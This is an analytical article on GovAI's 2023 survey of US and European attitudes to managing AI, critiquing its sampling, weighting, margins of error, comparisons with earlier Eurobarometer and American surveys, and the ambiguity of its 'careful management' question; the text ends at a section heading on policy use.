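# GovAI's 2023 survey of US and European public attitudes toward managing AI

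## What the survey asked, whom it reached and what people answered

In January and February 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and researchers at several American institutions surveyed 13,350 adults in the United States and ten European countries about artificial intelligence. GovAI published a first result on 17 April 2023 in a blog post by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues. The post, *Preliminary Survey Results*, reported that 91% of respondents agreed that AI "is a technology that requires careful management". This figure comes from one question in a much longer questionnaire, and the planned full report remains unpublished.

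The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit that researches AI policy and trains people to work on it. It split off from the University of Oxford in 2021. In its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), its director, Ben Garfinkel, describes the mission as helping important institutions make better decisions about AI. Eight people signed the survey post. Noemi Dreksler, who ran the survey, was from GovAI, as were David McCaffary, Markus Anderljung and GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe. Lauren Kahn worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, and Kate Mays at Syracuse University. The two senior authors were Michael C. Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse, who also had ties to Cornell and GovAI.

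### The question

The survey defined AI for respondents as "computer systems that perform tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence", and added that AI can do these things without explicit human instructions. A spam filter fits that definition about as well as a chatbot does. The statement about instructions suggests machines acting on their own, which may have nudged some respondents towards caution.

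Respondents then said how far they agreed or disagreed with the careful-management statement: "Artificial Intelligence (AI) is a technology that requires careful management." They could choose "totally agree", "tend to agree", "tend to disagree", "totally disagree" or "I don't know". With no middle option, people with mixed feelings had to lean one way or answer "I don't know". Overall agreement combines the first two answers, while strong agreement counts only "totally agree". The researchers adapted the statement from a 2017 Eurobarometer, one of the European Commission's public opinion surveys, and kept the answer options to compare results over time. They generally randomised the order of questions, which spreads any influence of one question on the next across the sample but does not remove it.

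### The two samples

YouGov surveyed 4,000 American adults online between 17 January and 8 February 2023, and Deltapoll surveyed 10,500 adults in the ten European countries between 17 January and 28 February.

YouGov draws its respondents from an online panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys. It recruits panel members through advertising and partnerships with websites, and describes the result as a nonprobability sample. Because people choose to join the panel, nobody knows each person's chance of selection. Researchers do know that chance in a probability sample, where they pick people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population.

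YouGov (2024) uses a two-stage method called matching to make such a panel resemble the country. The company first draws a random "target" sample from a high-quality source, then looks in its panel for the person most like each member of the target. For the GovAI survey, it drew the target from the 2019 American Community Survey, a very large US Census Bureau survey, and matched people on gender, age, race and education. YouGov started with 4,095 respondents and kept the 4,000 who matched best. Of these, 775 had also answered a 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe.

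Respondents in both samples answered two attention checks, questions that catch people who click without reading. The researchers kept people who failed one check and dropped those who failed both. In Europe that removed 1,150 people, or 11% of those interviewed, and left 9,350.

| Country | Respondents | Share of European sample |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3,144 | 33.6% |
| Poland | 896 | 9.6% |
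| Spain | 888 | 9.5% |
| Italy | 879 | 9.4% |
| France | 872 | 9.3% |
| Germany | 870 | 9.3% |
| Romania | 456 | 4.9% |
| Greece | 455 | 4.9% |
| Netherlands | 452 | 4.8% |
| Sweden | 438 | 4.7% |

YouGov and Deltapoll also ran verification checks of their own, which clients largely have to take on trust. The pollster Gary Langer gives a cautionary case from a different YouGov project. As Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, recounts, YouGov apologised to the Bible Society after finding that it had not properly applied some anti-fraud measures in a 2024 study, enough to shift the main result by a few points. Nothing suggests the same fault in the GovAI survey. Less is known about the European sample than the American one, because Dreksler and colleagues do not describe how Deltapoll recruited its respondents or whether it set quotas. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*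 (2026), which postdates the survey, asks researchers to disclose both. (AAPOR is the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the US professional body for pollsters.)

### Weighting

Ideally, a sample would match the population on every trait relevant to the topic (AAPOR, 2022), but it rarely does. Weighting partly corrects for this by counting some respondents more than others.

The European figures needed weighting because the number of respondents from each country was not proportional to its population. A third of the European respondents were British, though the UK has only about a sixth of the ten countries' combined population. Germany has more people than the UK but supplied only 870 respondents, compared with the UK's 3,144. A fair European average therefore has to give each British answer roughly half weight and each German answer roughly double weight.

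Each country's share of the total matters because countries answer differently. In 2017, 43% of Austrians and 65% of Bulgarians totally agreed with a statement much like the careful-management one, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* to the 2018 American survey. If one country differed from the rest by 22 percentage points, counting it as a third of the total instead of a sixth would move the average by almost 4 points.

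For the European sample, the researchers first weighted responses within each country to match targets for age and gender. They used raking, in which a program adjusts the weights to match the age targets, then the gender targets, and repeats until both fit at once. They then combined these weights with population weights for each country, which they calculated from the EU's Labour Force Survey.

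YouGov weighted the American sample more elaborately. It pooled the 4,000 respondents with the target data and used age, gender, race, years of education and region to estimate how likely each person was to belong to the target data. It sorted people into ten bands by that estimate and weighted the bands to match their sizes in the target data. It then adjusted the weights to match how people had voted in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections and combinations of gender, age, race and education.

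The American weights cover education, region and past vote, but the European weights cover none of them, which is a real weakness. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, tested weighting methods on more than 30,000 online interviews and found that the choice of traits mattered more than the statistical technique. Adding political traits to basic demographics cut the average bias by a further 1.4 points, while more complex techniques never improved on simple raking by more than 0.3 points. They count education among the core traits that pollsters have long used.

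Education could matter here because it is correlated with opinions about AI. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that educated Americans were more likely to support developing it. That is a different question from whether AI needs careful management, so the finding doesn't show which direction any European error would take. If Deltapoll's sample had too many graduates, the European figure is too high if graduates were more likely than other people to agree, and too low if they were less likely.

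As a hypothetical example, suppose graduates make up 45% of the sample but 30% of the population, and 95% of graduates agree, compared with 90% of everyone else. The survey's figure for overall agreement would then be less than one point too high. Strong agreement leaves more room for groups to differ, and a 15-point gap between graduates and others would make that figure off by more than 2 points.

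### Margin of error

The margin of error describes how far a random sample's percentage is likely to differ from the true percentage by chance. The simple formula at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. For 4,000 people and an even split, it gives 1.96 × √(0.25/4,000), or about ±1.5 percentage points. At 91% agreement, it gives ±0.9 points.

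Those margins would be too small even for a random sample. AAPOR (2016) warns that the simple formula understates the margin of error in many surveys, perhaps most, partly because weighting makes estimates less stable. A common correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If c were 0.5, the ±1.5 would become ±1.7.

The larger problem is that the formula assumes random selection, but panel members choose to join. A bigger sample doesn't fix this. When Mercer and colleagues raised their simulated samples from 2,000 to 8,000 people, the calculated margin shrank from ±1.8 to ±0.5 points, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points. Weighting also can't add people who had no chance of joining. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, points out that opt-in panels leave out everyone without internet access.

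*Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, a study by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, measured the error in six online samples of about 5,000 Americans each by comparing them with official statistics on matters such as voting and health. The average error was 5.8 points for the three opt-in samples and 2.6 for the three that recruited at random. An error of six points either way would put the GovAI figure between 85% and 97%. That is still a very large majority, though a difference of a point or two between groups would mean little.

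The comparison is loose because there is no official count of opinions to check an attitude question against. Pew's findings also give some reason to expect the error to be upward. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, against 1% to 2% in the randomly recruited panels. Pew's researchers attributed much of the error to people who make little effort to answer truthfully. The GovAI attention checks should have caught some of these respondents.

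Pollsters disagree about whether to publish a margin of error for such samples. Langer quotes an AAPOR statement that calls the practice "misleading". AAPOR's current code permits it if researchers define the measure and explain the model behind it in detail. Dreksler and colleagues give no margin in their text, and the ±1.5 calculated above is best treated as a minimum.

The survey was fairly careful by the standards of its field. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) looked at how 112 studies of opinion on AI had recruited their respondents. Only 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online without quotas or weights.

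### The answers

In Europe, 92% of respondents agreed that AI requires careful management, as did 91% in the United States. The rest disagreed or didn't know. The share who strongly agreed was 68% in Europe and 71% in the United States. All four percentages were higher than those from comparable surveys in 2017 and 2018.

The headline figure of 91% for both regions together is weighted by sample size, so Europe accounts for 70% of it and the United States for 30%. Those weights reflect how many interviews GovAI paid for in each region rather than the region's population. The weighting makes no practical difference because the two results are only a point apart.

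The share who strongly agreed was 3 points higher among Americans, but this may not reflect a real difference in opinion. The gap is larger than the margin of about 1.7 points that the simple formula gives for the difference between two random samples of these sizes. However, two companies collected the data from two panels, and only one of the samples was weighted for education. Any of these factors could produce a 3-point gap.

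### Timing and disclosures

Interviewing began about seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and ended two weeks before the company released GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Later that March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The survey post appeared in April, but people had answered before GPT-4 or the letter came out, so the 91% can't be a reaction to either, though ChatGPT may well have influenced it.

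Two of the authors changed jobs during the project. Dafoe joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Horowitz took leave from his professorship at Pennsylvania to work at the US Department of Defense. The authors declare no conflicts of interest and say they had planned the project and received its funding before either move. According to them, neither man could veto the survey's contents, its sample or the reporting of results, or had access to the data before publication. They also say that Dreksler handled questions about conflicts of interest and had the final say on what the survey asked. Ethics boards at Oxford, Cornell and Syracuse approved the study, and Pennsylvania's exempted it.

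These arrangements are sensible, but readers have only the researchers' word for them, and Dreksler worked for the organisation that Dafoe had founded. GovAI also has an interest in finding that the public wants AI managed carefully, because it exists to study how to manage AI. The borrowed wording gives some protection against that interest shaping the results, because the European Commission had put a very similar statement to Europeans six years earlier. Dreksler and colleagues do not name the survey's funder. GovAI says its largest donor up to 2024 was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

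## How the answers compare with earlier and later surveys

The survey's statement about managing AI is so mild that it would probably have drawn wide agreement in any year. Dreksler and colleagues concede that the wording encourages agreement. They therefore rely heavily on the change since earlier surveys, because any bias towards agreeing should cancel out in the comparison if it stays constant. They compare their American results with a 2018 survey and their European results with the 2017 Eurobarometer. The American comparison is fairly sound, but the European one is much weaker, and a 2024 Eurobarometer found that agreement had fallen.

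### The 2018 American survey

Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov in June 2018. For their paper, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they borrowed the careful-management statement from the Eurobarometer to compare Americans with Europeans. The Eurobarometer had asked about robots and AI together. To test whether that mattered, Zhang and Dafoe showed each respondent one of three statements, picked at random. Random assignment makes the three groups alike except for chance differences, so a large gap between their answers would have to come from the wording.

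| Statement about | Respondents | Totally agree | Tend to agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and robots | 656 | 51.4% | 30.1% | 5.4% | 13.1% |
| AI | 667 | 53.5% | 30.9% | 4.5% | 11.1% |
| Robots | 677 | 51.7% | 30.3% | 7.6% | 10.5% |

The percentages are from the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*. To test the gaps between groups, Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from −2 for "totally disagree" to 2 for "totally agree" and left out "I don't know". The AI group averaged 1.49, which was 0.03 higher than the AI-and-robots group and 0.09 higher than the robots group. The Centre reports a p-value of 0.146 for these differences. If wording had no effect, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about 15% of the time, and researchers usually call a difference significant only when that figure is below 5%.

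Overall agreement was 2.9 percentage points higher when the question mentioned only AI than when it mentioned AI and robots. The simple margin of error on that gap is about 4 points, so the wording could still have an effect, anywhere from −1 to 7 points. That range is small compared with 83% agreement, but not compared with some of the changes over time discussed below.

The table also explains why two reports of the same data give different figures for overall agreement. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of the 2018 survey's report, puts it at 82%, while the 2023 post puts it at 83%. Across all three groups, about 52.2% totally agreed and 30.4% tended to agree. Rounding each number before adding gives 82%, while adding first gives 82.6%, which rounds to 83%.

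Zhang and Dafoe also asked whether people supported developing AI. In all, 41% did, 22% opposed it, 28% took neither side and 10% didn't know. Since 83% agreed with the careful-management statement, at least 61% of the sample (83 minus 22) must have agreed with it without opposing AI's development. At least 24% must have both agreed and supported development, because 41% and 83% add up to 24 points more than 100%. Wanting AI managed carefully was therefore compatible with wanting it developed. Americans also didn't turn against AI soon afterwards. According to *Support for AI Development* (2024), a similar question ran weekly from 2020 through 2022, and in 82 weeks average support never fell below the midpoint of the scale.

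### The change in the United States

Between 2018 and 2023, overall agreement among Americans rose from 83% to 91%, and strong agreement rose from 52% to 71%. The share answering "I don't know" fell by 6 points. For random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the change would be about ±1.9 points for overall agreement and ±2.6 points for strong agreement, so chance is unlikely to explain either rise.

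The 2023 survey asked only about AI, so the closest comparison is with the 2018 group that also read about AI alone. Compared with that group, the increases are slightly smaller, at about 7 points for overall agreement and 17 points for strong agreement.

Overall agreement can grow because people who disagreed change their minds, or because people who had no opinion form one. Leaving out the "don't know" answers helps to separate the two. In 2018, 82.6% agreed, 5.8% disagreed and 11.6% didn't know. In 2023, 91% agreed and roughly 6% didn't know, which leaves about 3% who disagreed. The shares among people with an opinion are then:

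| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 82.6 / 88.4 = 93% | 91 / 94 = 97% |
| Strong agreement | 52.2 / 88.4 = 59% | 71 / 94 = 76% |

Among Americans with an opinion, overall agreement rose by only 3 or 4 points, while strong agreement rose by about 17. Most of the 8-point headline rise matches the fall in "don't know" answers. Agreement among people with an opinion had little room to rise, since 93% of them already agreed in 2018. The growth in strong agreement is the larger finding and would have made a better headline than the 91% overall agreement.

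Excluding "don't know" answers also removes an apparent gap between Americans and Europeans. The 2018 report ranked the United States near the bottom for agreement, at 82% against an EU average of 88%, and attributed this partly to the many Americans who answered "don't know". With those answers excluded, agreement was 93% in both the United States and the EU.

Using YouGov both times strengthens the American comparison, because any steady tilt in its panel should affect both years alike. But the questionnaires differed. In 2018, respondents read the definition of AI followed by five examples, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translation, spam filtering and diagnosing disease. Dreksler and colleagues print the same definition for 2023 without any examples. If reassuring examples made AI seem tamer in 2018, removing them could have raised agreement on its own. But the 2018 survey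 also opened with questions about global risks such as war and disease, which might have made people more cautious. These effects may be small, though nothing published allows anyone to measure them.

Other evidence makes a real shift in American opinion more believable. A 2025 review by Dreksler and colleagues cites surveys by Gillespie and colleagues in which the share of Americans who thought AI needed regulation rose from 57% in 2020 to 66% in 2022. The 2022 survey took place in October, before ChatGPT came out, so some of the movement towards caution may predate ChatGPT. However, the two surveys compared here are five years apart, so they can't show when the change in strong agreement happened.

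### The change in Europe

For Europe, Dreksler and colleagues report that overall agreement rose from 88% in 2017 to 92% in 2023, and strong agreement from 53% to 68%. "Don't know" answers stayed about the same, so the overall rise must have come from fewer people disagreeing. But the two surveys differed in wording, countries covered and how they reached people.

The 2017 statement was about "robots and artificial intelligence", while the 2023 statement was about AI only. In the American experiment, agreement was 2.9 points higher when the statement mentioned only AI. That gap could be chance, but if it is real and Europeans react the same way, the change in wording explains most of the 4-point rise in agreement. It explains very little of the rise in strong agreement, where the experimental gap was only 2 points.

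The Eurobarometer covered all 28 countries then in the European Union, and GovAI covered ten of them. In those ten, overall agreement in 2017 ranged from 75% in Romania to 96% in the Netherlands. Weighting them by approximate population gives 89% overall agreement and 54% strong agreement. With that baseline, the European rises become about 3 points for overall agreement and 14 points for strong agreement.

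The difference in interview method is harder to adjust for. The 2017 Eurobarometer was a face-to-face survey, according to Innovators Magazine, while Deltapoll's respondents answered online. People may be more or less likely to choose "totally agree" online than in front of an interviewer, and neither survey tested this. The two methods also reach different people, because those online surveys miss tend to be older and less educated.

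The European weights ignored education, so too many graduates in Deltapoll's sample would probably have made its figure for overall agreement a little too high. In a later Eurobarometer, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2024), people who had spent longer in education were more likely to agree with the careful-management statement, as were people in towns compared with those in rural villages. The gaps between groups in 2024 were modest (88% of public-sector workers agreed, against 78% of people in farming, forestry and fishing), so the error may be only a point or two, though that is a large part of a 3-point rise.

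Differences in wording and countries explain only a few points of the 15-point rise in strong agreement between 2017 and 2023, and interview method would need to have a large effect to explain the rest. The 2024 results make it doubtful that strong agreement really increased, although the 2017 and 2023 figures alone would suggest that it did.

### The 2024 Eurobarometer

Between 25 April and 22 May 2024, the research company Verian interviewed 26,415 people in the EU's 27 member states for the Commission. It selected households at random in most countries and interviewed people face to face, though partly by video in a few countries. Overall, 84% agreed with the statement "Robots and Artificial Intelligence are technologies that require careful management", including 51% who totally agreed, while 12% disagreed.

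The Commission reports that agreement has fallen by 4 points since 2017 and disagreement has risen by 5. Britain's departure from the EU hardly affects this comparison, because removing British respondents would lower the 2017 average by less than half a point.

Eurobarometer surveys had used similar statements since 2012, at first only about robots. The 2012 and 2014 figures below are from Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*.

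| Survey | Place | Subject | Overall agreement | Strong agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurobarometer 2012 | EU | Robots | 91% | – |
| Eurobarometer 2014 | EU | Robots | 89% | – |
| Eurobarometer 2017 | EU | Robots and AI | 88% | 53% |
| Zhang and Dafoe 2018 | United States | AI, robots or both | 83% | 52% |
| GovAI 2023 | United States | AI | 91% | 71% |
| GovAI 2023 | Ten European countries | AI | 92% | 68% |
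| Eurobarometer 2024 | EU | Robots and AI | 84% | 51% |

Agreement has fallen with each successive Eurobarometer, and the 2023 result is well above that trend. If every figure in the table accurately measured the same opinion, strong agreement in Europe would have risen by 15 points between 2017 and early 2023 and then fallen by 17 in little more than a year. Such a reversal is hard to explain. More likely, the online survey and the face-to-face surveys produce different levels of agreement, in which case the gap between 2017 and 2023 is weak evidence of how opinion changed.

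The 2024 survey's focus on work also complicates its figures. Before reaching the careful-management statement, respondents heard a definition of AI that mentioned monitoring and evaluating workers, then answered a question about robots and AI in the workplace. Interviewers read out the statement as one of nine, in rotating order. Many of the nine were about jobs or colleagues, and five were new since 2017. The careful-management statement itself did not mention the workplace.

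The Commission's press release of 13 February 2025, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence*, misdescribed what 84% of respondents had agreed to. It said they thought AI requires careful management "to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace", but the survey statement gave no purpose and also covered robots. Privacy and transparency at work came up in a separate question about which rules would be important.

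There is also reason to doubt that the fall since 2017 means Europeans have become less cautious. The survey repeated four statements from 2017, and agreement with all four fell. It fell by 8 points for the claim that robots and AI will destroy more jobs than they create, by 6 for the claim that they steal people's jobs, and by 5 for the claim that they are good for society. If people had grown more relaxed about AI, they should have agreed more with the last claim. The drop in agreement with both favourable and unfavourable statements suggests that respondents in 2024 were less inclined to agree with statements in general, perhaps because the list was longer or the surrounding questions had changed.

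Trends also differed by country, with agreement falling in 20 member states and rising in seven. In Finland, overall agreement rose by 5 points to 97%, and strong agreement rose from 63% to 79%. In Sweden, strong agreement rose from 75% to 83%. In Romania, overall agreement fell by 8 points to 67%. The gap between the highest and lowest countries widened from 21 points in 2017 to 30 in 2024. Consensus may have strengthened in parts of northern Europe, but these results don't support that claim for the EU as a whole.

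GovAI could help settle the matter by publishing its 2023 results for each country. If its figures for Sweden and Romania were both far above the Eurobarometer's, that would suggest that the survey method explains the gap. For now, the European evidence supports a consistently high level of agreement, somewhere between 84% and 92%, with no clear trend. The 2025 review by Dreksler and colleagues lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies, which put the same question to comparable samples year after year, among the main gaps in research on attitudes to AI.

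### The Americans who answered twice

GovAI has better evidence on change in the United States, from 775 people who took part in both 2018 and 2023. Their answers could show who changed their minds, which separate samples can't. A 19-point rise in strong agreement might mean that 19% of people moved up to "totally agree" and nobody moved away from it. It might equally mean that 35% moved up and 16% moved down, which would suggest much less settled opinions. The repeat interviews could also show how people who said "I don't know" in 2018 answered in 2023. The calculation above uses only totals, so it assumes nothing about that.

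Interviewing the same people also measures change more precisely. The margin of error on the change is 1.96 × √(v₁ + v₂ − 2r√(v₁v₂)), where r is the correlation between a person's two answers and v₁ and v₂ are the values of p(1 − p)/n for the two years, with p the share giving an answer and n the number of people interviewed. If 52% strongly agreed in one year and 71% in the other, two separate random samples of 775 people (r = 0) would give a margin of about ±4.8 points. Interviewing the same 775 people twice, with a correlation of 0.5, would reduce it to about ±3.4 points.

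The group includes nobody who came of age after the 2018 survey, and people who stay on a polling panel for five years may differ from those who leave. Answering questions about AI in 2018 may also have made its members pay more attention to the subject. Because of the wording experiment, probably only about 260 of the 775 read the statement about AI alone that year, so an exact comparison would use a rather small sample.

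Returning respondents make up 19% of the 2023 American sample. If they were 10 points more likely than new respondents to agree strongly, including them would have raised the published American figure by about 2 points, far too little to explain a 19-point rise. Dreksler and colleagues planned to analyse this group in their full report but have not published any results from that analysis.

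## What agreement that AI needs careful management shows

The statement that AI needs careful management leaves open who should manage it, how, and what should be given up for it. People who want strict licensing laws can agree with it, and so can people who think AI companies should write their own rules. Supporters of faster development can also agree, since skilled management might speed a technology up. Someone who wants AI banned might agree because the survey item offers no stronger option. Only people who think AI needs no particular care have a clear reason to disagree, and about 3% of Americans disagreed in 2023.

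Agreement therefore shows little more than that the public isn't complacent about AI. In their 2023 post, Dreksler and colleagues partly accept this modest reading, writing that, at the very least, the public doesn't seem to favour "move fast and break things", Facebook's motto until 2014. They also accept that somebody still has to work out what kind of management people want. But they go too far when they describe the public as "increasingly aware of how important it is" to manage AI carefully, and when they refer to the "demands" of a consensus, since respondents only agreed with a statement that a pollster gave them.

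The 2018 American survey had a similar gap. According to *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Americans rated all 13 problems on a list as important for "tech companies and governments" to manage carefully. Respondents could not indicate whether they wanted companies, governments or both to act.

Researchers can separate these views with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random, showing how much each feature matters to them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one conducted in December 2025 in seven countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany. People generally put safety before innovation and preferred public governance to self-regulation by companies, neither of which researchers could have learned by asking whether AI needs careful management.

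### Acquiescence bias

Some respondents agree with a statement regardless of its content, a tendency called acquiescence bias. They may be hurrying, being polite, or agreeing because it is easiest when they have no firm view. In their 2025 review of opinion research, Dreksler and colleagues cite Pew research in which 4% to 7% of respondents from opt-in online sources gave bogus answers that leaned consistently positive.

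People who agree with any statement would inflate the GovAI result only slightly unless they made up a large share of the sample. Let a be their share and t the share of everyone else who agrees that AI needs careful management. Overall agreement is then a + (1 − a)t. If overall agreement is 91%, t is 90% when a is 7% and 89% when a is 20%. It would fall below half only if a were more than 82%.

A subtler form of the bias affects people who read the question but have no settled opinion. In July 2023, YouGov asked American voters two questions that suggest how large this effect can be. The questions were for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution on AI. In one, 82% agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves, and 13% disagreed. The other gave a short argument for government regulation and one for self-regulation, then asked what people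 thought. 57% chose government regulation, 18% chose self-regulation and 26% were unsure. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which the research group updated until 2024, lists both results under a single poll of 1,001 voters.

The 25-point gap doesn't measure acquiescence alone, because a person can distrust executives without trusting government. Among people who took a side, the gap was only 10 points (86% versus 76%). Much of the 25-point gap therefore seems to come from people who agreed with a one-sided statement but couldn't choose when they saw an alternative. The careful-management statement offers no alternative, so many such people probably agreed with it.

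Reversing a statement is another way to check for the bias. An October 2022 survey by Gillespie and colleagues, included in Dreksler and colleagues' review, asked people in several countries whether AI regulation was *not* needed. A tendency to agree would have pushed the answers against regulation, yet 71% disagreed and only 17% agreed, so broad support for some control of AI evidently doesn't depend on that tendency. GovAI could have run the same check by giving half its sample a statement that AI needs no special management.

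### The authors' reply

In a footnote to the 2023 post, Dreksler and colleagues concede that this kind of question "invites consent", but they argue that if agreement rises while the wording stays the same, that still points to a real shift in opinion.

The reply is sound if a is fixed, because by the formula above, overall agreement then changes by (1 − a) times the change in t. Automatic agreement would make any rise in t look slightly smaller, but couldn't create the appearance of one. An increase in a could, but a would have to grow a lot. To lift American agreement from 83% to 91% with no change in t, at least 47% of the 2023 sample would have had to agree automatically.

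The reply is weaker for Europe, where the wording and the interview method changed, so the bias toward agreeing may have changed too. Even in the United States, fewer people answered "don't know" in 2023, and those who stopped giving that answer may have held the weakest views. Publicity about ChatGPT could have made them feel that they ought to have an opinion, and agreeing would have been the easy choice. The published totals don't show whether this happened or people changed their minds after thinking about the issue.

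A measure that starts near 90% also has little room to rise. American overall agreement could have gained at most 17 points after 2018, and it gained 8. One way to allow for this limit is to compare odds, the number of people who agree for each person who doesn't. Both odds roughly doubled, from 4.9 to 10.1 for overall agreement and from 1.1 to 2.4 for strong agreement, so the 8-point and 19-point rises are about the same size on that scale. However, fewer "don't know" answers account for much of the rise in overall agreement.

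The ceiling matters even more for future surveys. Even if Americans became far more worried about AI, overall agreement could rise by only 9 more points. Strong agreement could rise by 29, so it would be the better figure to track.

### Careful management and government regulation

For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues asked people about careful management and government regulation separately in April and May 2021. They surveyed 3,524 American adults through Lucid, an online survey platform, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and region. They also surveyed 425 master's students who had just taken a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech. They call the students experts, which is too strong a word, since most worked in computing but only about 12% worked directly in AI.

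After reading GovAI's definition of AI and five examples, respondents rated on five-point scales their support for AI being "carefully managed" and being "regulated by the government". Both groups strongly supported careful management, but their support for government regulation was more limited. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call the gap among the public "sizable" and show it in a chart, but give no percentages in the text. Dreksler and colleagues describe support for regulation in the same data as "far lower", although supporters still outnumbered opponents. On specific uses of AI, the public's support for regulation stayed just under 50%, with many people undecided, except on autonomous weapons, where a majority favoured regulation.

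The student group, which had more training in AI, supported careful management more than the public did, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale. The two groups' support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance.

Wariness of AI also did not reliably go with support for regulation. Older and more conservative respondents saw less benefit in AI and were less keen on its use, but were also less willing to have the government regulate it. People with higher incomes, city dwellers and people with analytical jobs were keener on using AI and also more likely to want it managed and regulated.

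O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also modelled which factors explained public support for careful management. Their full model accounted for 23.5% of the variation in support. Removing the effect of expected benefits from AI lowered that only to 22.0%, while removing four general values (individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology) lowered it to 9.0%. People's views on managing AI seem to depend more on these values than on the benefits they expect from AI.

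Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, could exaggerate that result. The survey's statements on individualism and egalitarianism were all worded in the same direction, because mixed wording had proved unreliable in small pilots. Anyone with this tendency would score high on both values and might also support careful management. But removing inattentive respondents made little difference to the main results.

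The 2021 ratings aren't directly comparable with GovAI's 91%, because the 2021 scale had a middle option. Asking about management and regulation together may also have encouraged people to treat them differently. The gap between the two may be smaller now, since Pew Research Center (2025) found that the American public and AI experts both worried about lax government oversight. Even so, the 2021 gap is reason enough not to quote 91% as support for regulation.

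### Agreement and priority

People can agree that AI needs careful management without giving it much thought. In the 2018 American survey, 83% of respondents agreed with the careful-management statement. At the start of the survey, each respondent had also considered five of 15 global risks, meaning events that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population, and estimated how likely each was within ten years and how severe it would be. The Centre for the Governance of AI reports that respondents placed harm from AI among the less likely and less severe risks, alongside synthetic biology. They thought natural disasters, cyber attacks and extreme weather were the most likely.

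The Centre suggests that AI may have ranked low because the average American did not see it as a substantial global risk, or because people worried about advanced AI but expected the harm to come more than ten years later. In support of the second explanation, 12% thought that high-level machine intelligence, which could outdo the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks, would be extremely bad, and another 21% thought it would be bad on balance. But the median respondent gave such machines a 54% chance of arriving within ten years, so the second explanation holds only if people expected a further delay between the machines' arrival and the harm.

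AI ranked low in early 2023 as well. The polling company Public First asked 2,052 Americans that March about seven dangers over the next 50 years. According to AI Impacts' list, 56% were worried about AI, which put it sixth. In an April 2023 poll by the think tank Rethink Priorities, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, but 71% worried about its effects in daily life only a little or not at all. Later that year, AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reported that under 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue.

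Those rankings are too old to show where AI stands with voters now. Later surveys suggest that it matters more, though they are better evidence of concern than of rank. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, 73% of American adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development. Eileen Yam of Pew told the 80,000 Hours podcast that 36% of the public thought people were making too little of AI, and another 36% thought they had it about right. Local building projects can become voting issues, unlike general statements about managing AI, and ScienceBlog, a science news site, reports a survey in which nearly half of respondents opposed new AI data centres in their area and only 21% supported them.

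These results don't show whether people would put AI ahead of prices, healthcare or immigration when choosing a candidate. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues wrote that they had not seen enough research on how people weigh AI policy against other political issues, or on how their attitudes affect what they do politically.

### Relying on one question

Advice in the same review applies directly to the 2023 survey, which the review's lead author had run. Dreksler and colleagues warn that a few short questions rarely capture views on a complicated subject, partly because one question often covers several ideas. They recommend combining answers to several questions into one measure, which reduces random noise. In their database, 65% of AI surveys relied on single questions and 35% used combined measures.

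The standard formula for the reliability of a combined score is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of questions, r is the average correlation between their answers, and a reliability of 1 would mean no random noise. With a correlation of 0.3, one question has a reliability of 0.3 and five together have 0.68. Random noise is a minor problem for a national average from 13,350 people, because individual errors largely cancel out, but it matters more for explaining why one person agrees more strongly than another. To resolve the ambiguity of "careful management", GovAI would need to ask separately who should manage AI, how, and what people would give up for it, and report each result separately.

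The review's advice on wording is to check what respondents saw before they answered, including definitions, arguments and earlier questions. GovAI published the exact statement and its definition of AI, but has held back the full questionnaire until the final report. Readers therefore can't tell whether earlier questions about AI's dangers or benefits influenced the answers.

GovAI's survey offered a "don't know" option, as did only 11% of questions in the database. Without one, people may invent an opinion. The headline figure includes the "don't know" answers, so it is lower than the 97% agreement among Americans who had an opinion.

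The review also recommends measuring how much respondents know about the subject. GovAI planned to examine familiarity with AI in its full report. Until it does, nobody can tell whether the people who agreed most strongly knew AI well or had barely heard of it.

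## How the survey has been used in policy debate

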